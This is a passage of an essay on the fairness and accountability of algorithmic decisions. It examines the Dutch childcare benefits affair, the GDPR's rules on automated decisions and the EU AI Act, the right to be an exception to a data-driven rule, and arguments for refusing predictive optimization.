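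Asking people for their views is not enough. In one of Mushkani's cases, participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, and workshops reduced these to six criteria. The researchers collected 37,710 comparisons between images and used them to train an image generator. But the training method required a winner for each pair, which was chosen by majority vote. People who saw no difference or disagreed for good reasons therefore had little influence. Participants had helped choose the criteria but not how their answers were combined. Amsterdam's Participation Council likewise influenced Smart Check's features but could not stop the pilot.

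The early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States comes close to passing the test. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes how officials put people into broad groups, such as healthcare workers, older people and essential workers. The groups were crude, and who deserves to go first is a contested question, but the groups mattered only while vaccines were scarce. The public could understand the reasons for each group and argue about them, and officials were still debating the later groups while the first ones were being vaccinated. States could also set their own order. A ranking by predicted risk of death would have aimed more directly at saving lives, but nobody could have worked out when their turn would come.

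Appeals are the weak point, because public debate does little for one person placed in the wrong group. The short wait partly made up for this, since every American adult was eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine by late April 2021. Public debate also favours people who have an organisation to speak for them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair fails the test badly. The tax office paid working parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their estimates of their income and hours of care, and settled the account later. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found that the officials who checked the applications with the highest risk scores got no explanation of those scores.

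The parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. Until October 2019 the tax office, with the support of the country's highest administrative court, read the law as all or nothing: parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit. Samira, an invented parent, has childcare costs of €12,000. The benefit covers €10,800 and she pays the other €1,200, but she can find receipts for only €1,000. A proportional rule would entitle her to

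€10,800 × 11,800 / 12,000 = €10,620,

so she would owe €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €10,800.

The law had no hardship clause, so officials and judges thought they could not reduce a debt even if the debt would ruin a family. If the office attributed the debt to the parents' intent or gross negligence, it also refused to let them pay in instalments they could afford. Some families lost their homes.

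Parents had little chance of contesting any of this. The office asked for missing documents without saying which ones, took years to answer objections, and sent some parents files with most of the text blacked out. The courts kept applying the strict rule. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the office €2.75 million the next year. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021.

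All four conditions for flattening are present. The tax office often treated lost receipts, misunderstood forms, dishonest childminding agencies and deliberate lies all as fraud, kept too little information to tell them apart, and made it nearly impossible for parents to explain what had happened.

### Separating the model from the law

The office was reclaiming whole years of benefit before the model existed. In 2014 its staff stopped payments to more than 200 families because they all used the same childminding agency, which the staff suspected of fraud. Wang and colleagues therefore give the model too much of the blame when they say, in a summary of their paper, that the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents.

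The government's own criteria for recognising victims also mainly describe what officials did. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five signs that the office was biased against a parent: officials stopped the benefit without an individual assessment, demanded too many documents, carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask again when information was missing, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. All five could have occurred even if officials had picked the parents at random.

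Invented figures help separate the two harms. Suppose every parent has a shortfall like Samira's, and the model selects 5% of Dutch parents and 10% of non-Dutch parents for checks. The table shows the average demand per parent, including those who aren't checked.

| | Dutch parents | Non-Dutch parents |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule, unequal checks | €540 | €1,080 |
| All-or-nothing rule, 5% of each group checked | €540 | €540 |
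| Proportional rule, unequal checks | €9 | €18 |

Equal checks would end the discrimination but still leave one parent in 20 with a bill for €10,800. The proportional rule would cut the amount demanded by 98%, though non-Dutch parents would still get twice as many demands. The model affected who was harmed, while the law and its enforcement determined how badly. An audit of the model alone could have detected its use of nationality but missed the rule that turned a missing €200 into a debt of €10,800.

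### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the whole recovery effort, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of the government's answers to the lower house of parliament. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

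A quick first check had turned down 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised. They did not have to appeal, because everyone who applied was due a full assessment. Only 92 parents whom the full assessment rejected had won recognition by objecting, although 8,703 objections of all kinds were still open. The automatic full assessment seems to have corrected far more mistakes than the right to object. Courts had also ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

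The full assessment may have been too generous. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises a report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents wrongly received compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën calls this account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the tax office had stopped because they supposedly never answered its letters. The ministry says the postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. It refuses to reassess anyone, so nobody is likely to find out how many payments were mistaken. After what had happened, the ministry was probably right to accept some mistaken payments rather than make parents prove their case again.

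Many parents are still waiting. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had claimed for losses beyond the standard payment, and the ministry expected about 26,000 claims in total. It wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675 to meet that target. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) describes a bill from October that would set clearer steps and deadlines for the support parents get from their municipalities.

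Children are less well protected. According to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), the government will not for now carry out a promised review of all cases in which children of affected parents went into care. But Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that on 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one parent's children.

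### Rights of review and explanation in Europe

The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

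The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been accountable for the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

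In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had actually used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

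These rulings would help Ruth if she applied for a job in Europe. The vendor could not avoid responsibility simply by saying that the recruiter made the decision, and she might learn that a gap of three months would have put her above the threshold. She could then tell somebody about her father and contest the result, but she would have no right to make the vendor stop counting gaps. Article 22 might have done even less for the Dutch parents, because the model only selected applications for checking and officials then made the decisions that ruined people.

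The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It treats systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits as high-risk, including those that help an authority to reclaim a benefit. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even if a human made it, which would have suited the Dutch parents' case better than Article 22.

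The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Those dates still stood in early December 2026. The Commission has also proposed loosening Article 22 to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

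### A right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that nobody should presume a rule learned from data suits a particular person. Under the right they propose, a decision-maker would need enough reason to believe that someone is not an exception to the rule before using it to harm them, and greater harm would require stronger reason. The right would apply whether the decision is made by a machine or by a person using one.

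The decision-maker would first assess the harm, then consider individualization, or how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, and uncertainty. Better data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because some things are not settled yet. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court deciding at birth whether to lock up a child for life as a future murderer. Even if the court had every fact available that day, too much would depend on what happened later.

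Ruth's score does poorly on both. It uses only four facts about her and is based on 40 past hires. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, a range that includes the 50% threshold. More records would narrow the range, but even if the true rate were known to be exactly 45%, nobody could know which group Ruth would end up in.

A decision can violate this right even when its outcome is correct. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of the sentences would happen to be correct, but every defendant would have a complaint. A careful decision can also turn out wrong without violating the right. This distinction helps a defendant held in jail before trial, because he can complain about how the decision was made without having to prove that he would have come to court, which he can never do.

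Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American discrimination law:

1. The person shows that the decision-maker failed to deal properly with harm, individualization or uncertainty.
2. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed others disproportionately.
3. The person can still win by describing a better procedure that avoids those costs.

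Cen and Raghavan apply the idea to the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal, reasoning that using gender made the score more accurate and that Loomis could have denied or explained the information about him. Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy is an average, so it does not show that the score suited Loomis. They also think it unreasonable to expect a defendant to check a system he cannot see.

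The right works best where a state wants to impose a burden and can choose not to. Under it, the Dutch tax office would have had to presume that Samira's missing receipt was not fraud. The right is harder to apply to hiring. If the insurer can hold only 50 interviews, giving Ruth the benefit of the doubt means turning down someone else whose prospects may be just as uncertain. The right also depends on somebody judging exceptions well, which most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did not.

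### The case for refusal

Wang and colleagues think that many of these systems should not be in use at all. Their target is "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is an example. Software that applies a fixed eligibility rule is not, and nor is software that predicts where crimes will happen. They make seven objections:

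- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Someone likely to miss a hearing may need a reminder rather than a cell.
- The label often differs from what the institution cares about.
- The training data rarely match the people on whom the system is used.
- Much of people's future is unpredictable.
- Adjusting an algorithm cannot remove the causes of differences between groups.
- Proper explanations and appeals cost so much that they use up the promised savings.
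- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

The fourth objection also applies to well-funded products. The healthcare software company Epic claimed that its sepsis prediction tool would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not at least 76% of the time. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, an independent study found that the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

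Wang and colleagues examined eight systems, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the health-cost software, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default. Developers should have to answer 27 questions before using one, so that critics don't have to prove harm afterwards. The need for justification is greatest when a government imposes a serious burden on people who cannot go elsewhere, and much smaller when an agency uses predictions to advertise holidays.

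They show how strange the practice is by imagining a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Teenagers in rich neighbourhoods get more licences, families move to improve their children's scores, and nobody can plan for when a child will drive. Schauer would point out that an age limit is also a generalization, and a cruder one. But everyone turns 16 eventually and knows when, so an age limit delays people without marking some of them as dangerous.

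### What refusal leaves behind

A system found to have seven faults may still be no worse than what it would replace. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to its biased caseworkers, and a court that gave up its risk score would go back to judges' own predictions, which may be less accurate.

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predictions to move hip and knee replacements away from the patients most likely to die within a year. They estimated that withholding surgery from the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that nearly 80% of these refusals would be wrong. That figure doesn't account for the other patients who would receive the roughly 49,000 operations, most of whom would live to benefit. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how much each group needs the surgery, which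 a prediction of death does not measure.

They concede much of the general point. They write that removing a hiring algorithm without changing the institution "does nothing to improve the root cause of failures", and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do when nobody knows which practice is better. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer of a new system, who has the data and can often arrange a trial, as the Colorado county did. But an agency should also have to measure its existing practice, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers, so that an old procedure doesn't escape scrutiny merely because nobody has tested it.

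Legislators have banned some uses without requiring such a comparison. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime.

### Changing the policy

Wang and colleagues' alternatives include broad categories, as with the vaccines, and partial lotteries. An employer could set a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who meets it. Ruth would then have the same chance as someone the software scored at 0.55, which is reasonable if 40 records are hardly enough to distinguish between them. A lottery would be much harder to defend for bail, where people in the same position have a strong claim to the same treatment.

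A government may also be able to change the policy so that there is less to predict. People in what Selbst and colleagues call the solutionism trap overlook this option. In their December 2021 agreement, the Dutch coalition parties promised to cover 95% of childcare costs for working parents, whatever their income, and to pay the money directly to the provider. Later governments have postponed the plan more than once. Under such a scheme, Samira would not have to estimate her income or hold thousands of euros that the state might reclaim. Officials would still have to check that parents worked and that providers delivered the care, but they would have far fewer reasons to investigate families.

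A single rate for everyone is simpler, but it would give the extra money to richer families. Suppose the state now pays 95% of the cost for the poorest families and a third for the richest. If childcare costs €12,000 a year and everyone moves to 95%, the richest families each get €7,400 more and the poorest get no extra money. The poorest would gain protection from sudden debt, which may matter a great deal to them after the benefits affair. A government that cannot afford the full reform could still adopt a proportional repayment rule, a hardship clause and affordable instalments. Those changes would have prevented most of the ruin even with the old model, but the government would still have had to remove nationality from the model to stop it from discriminating.
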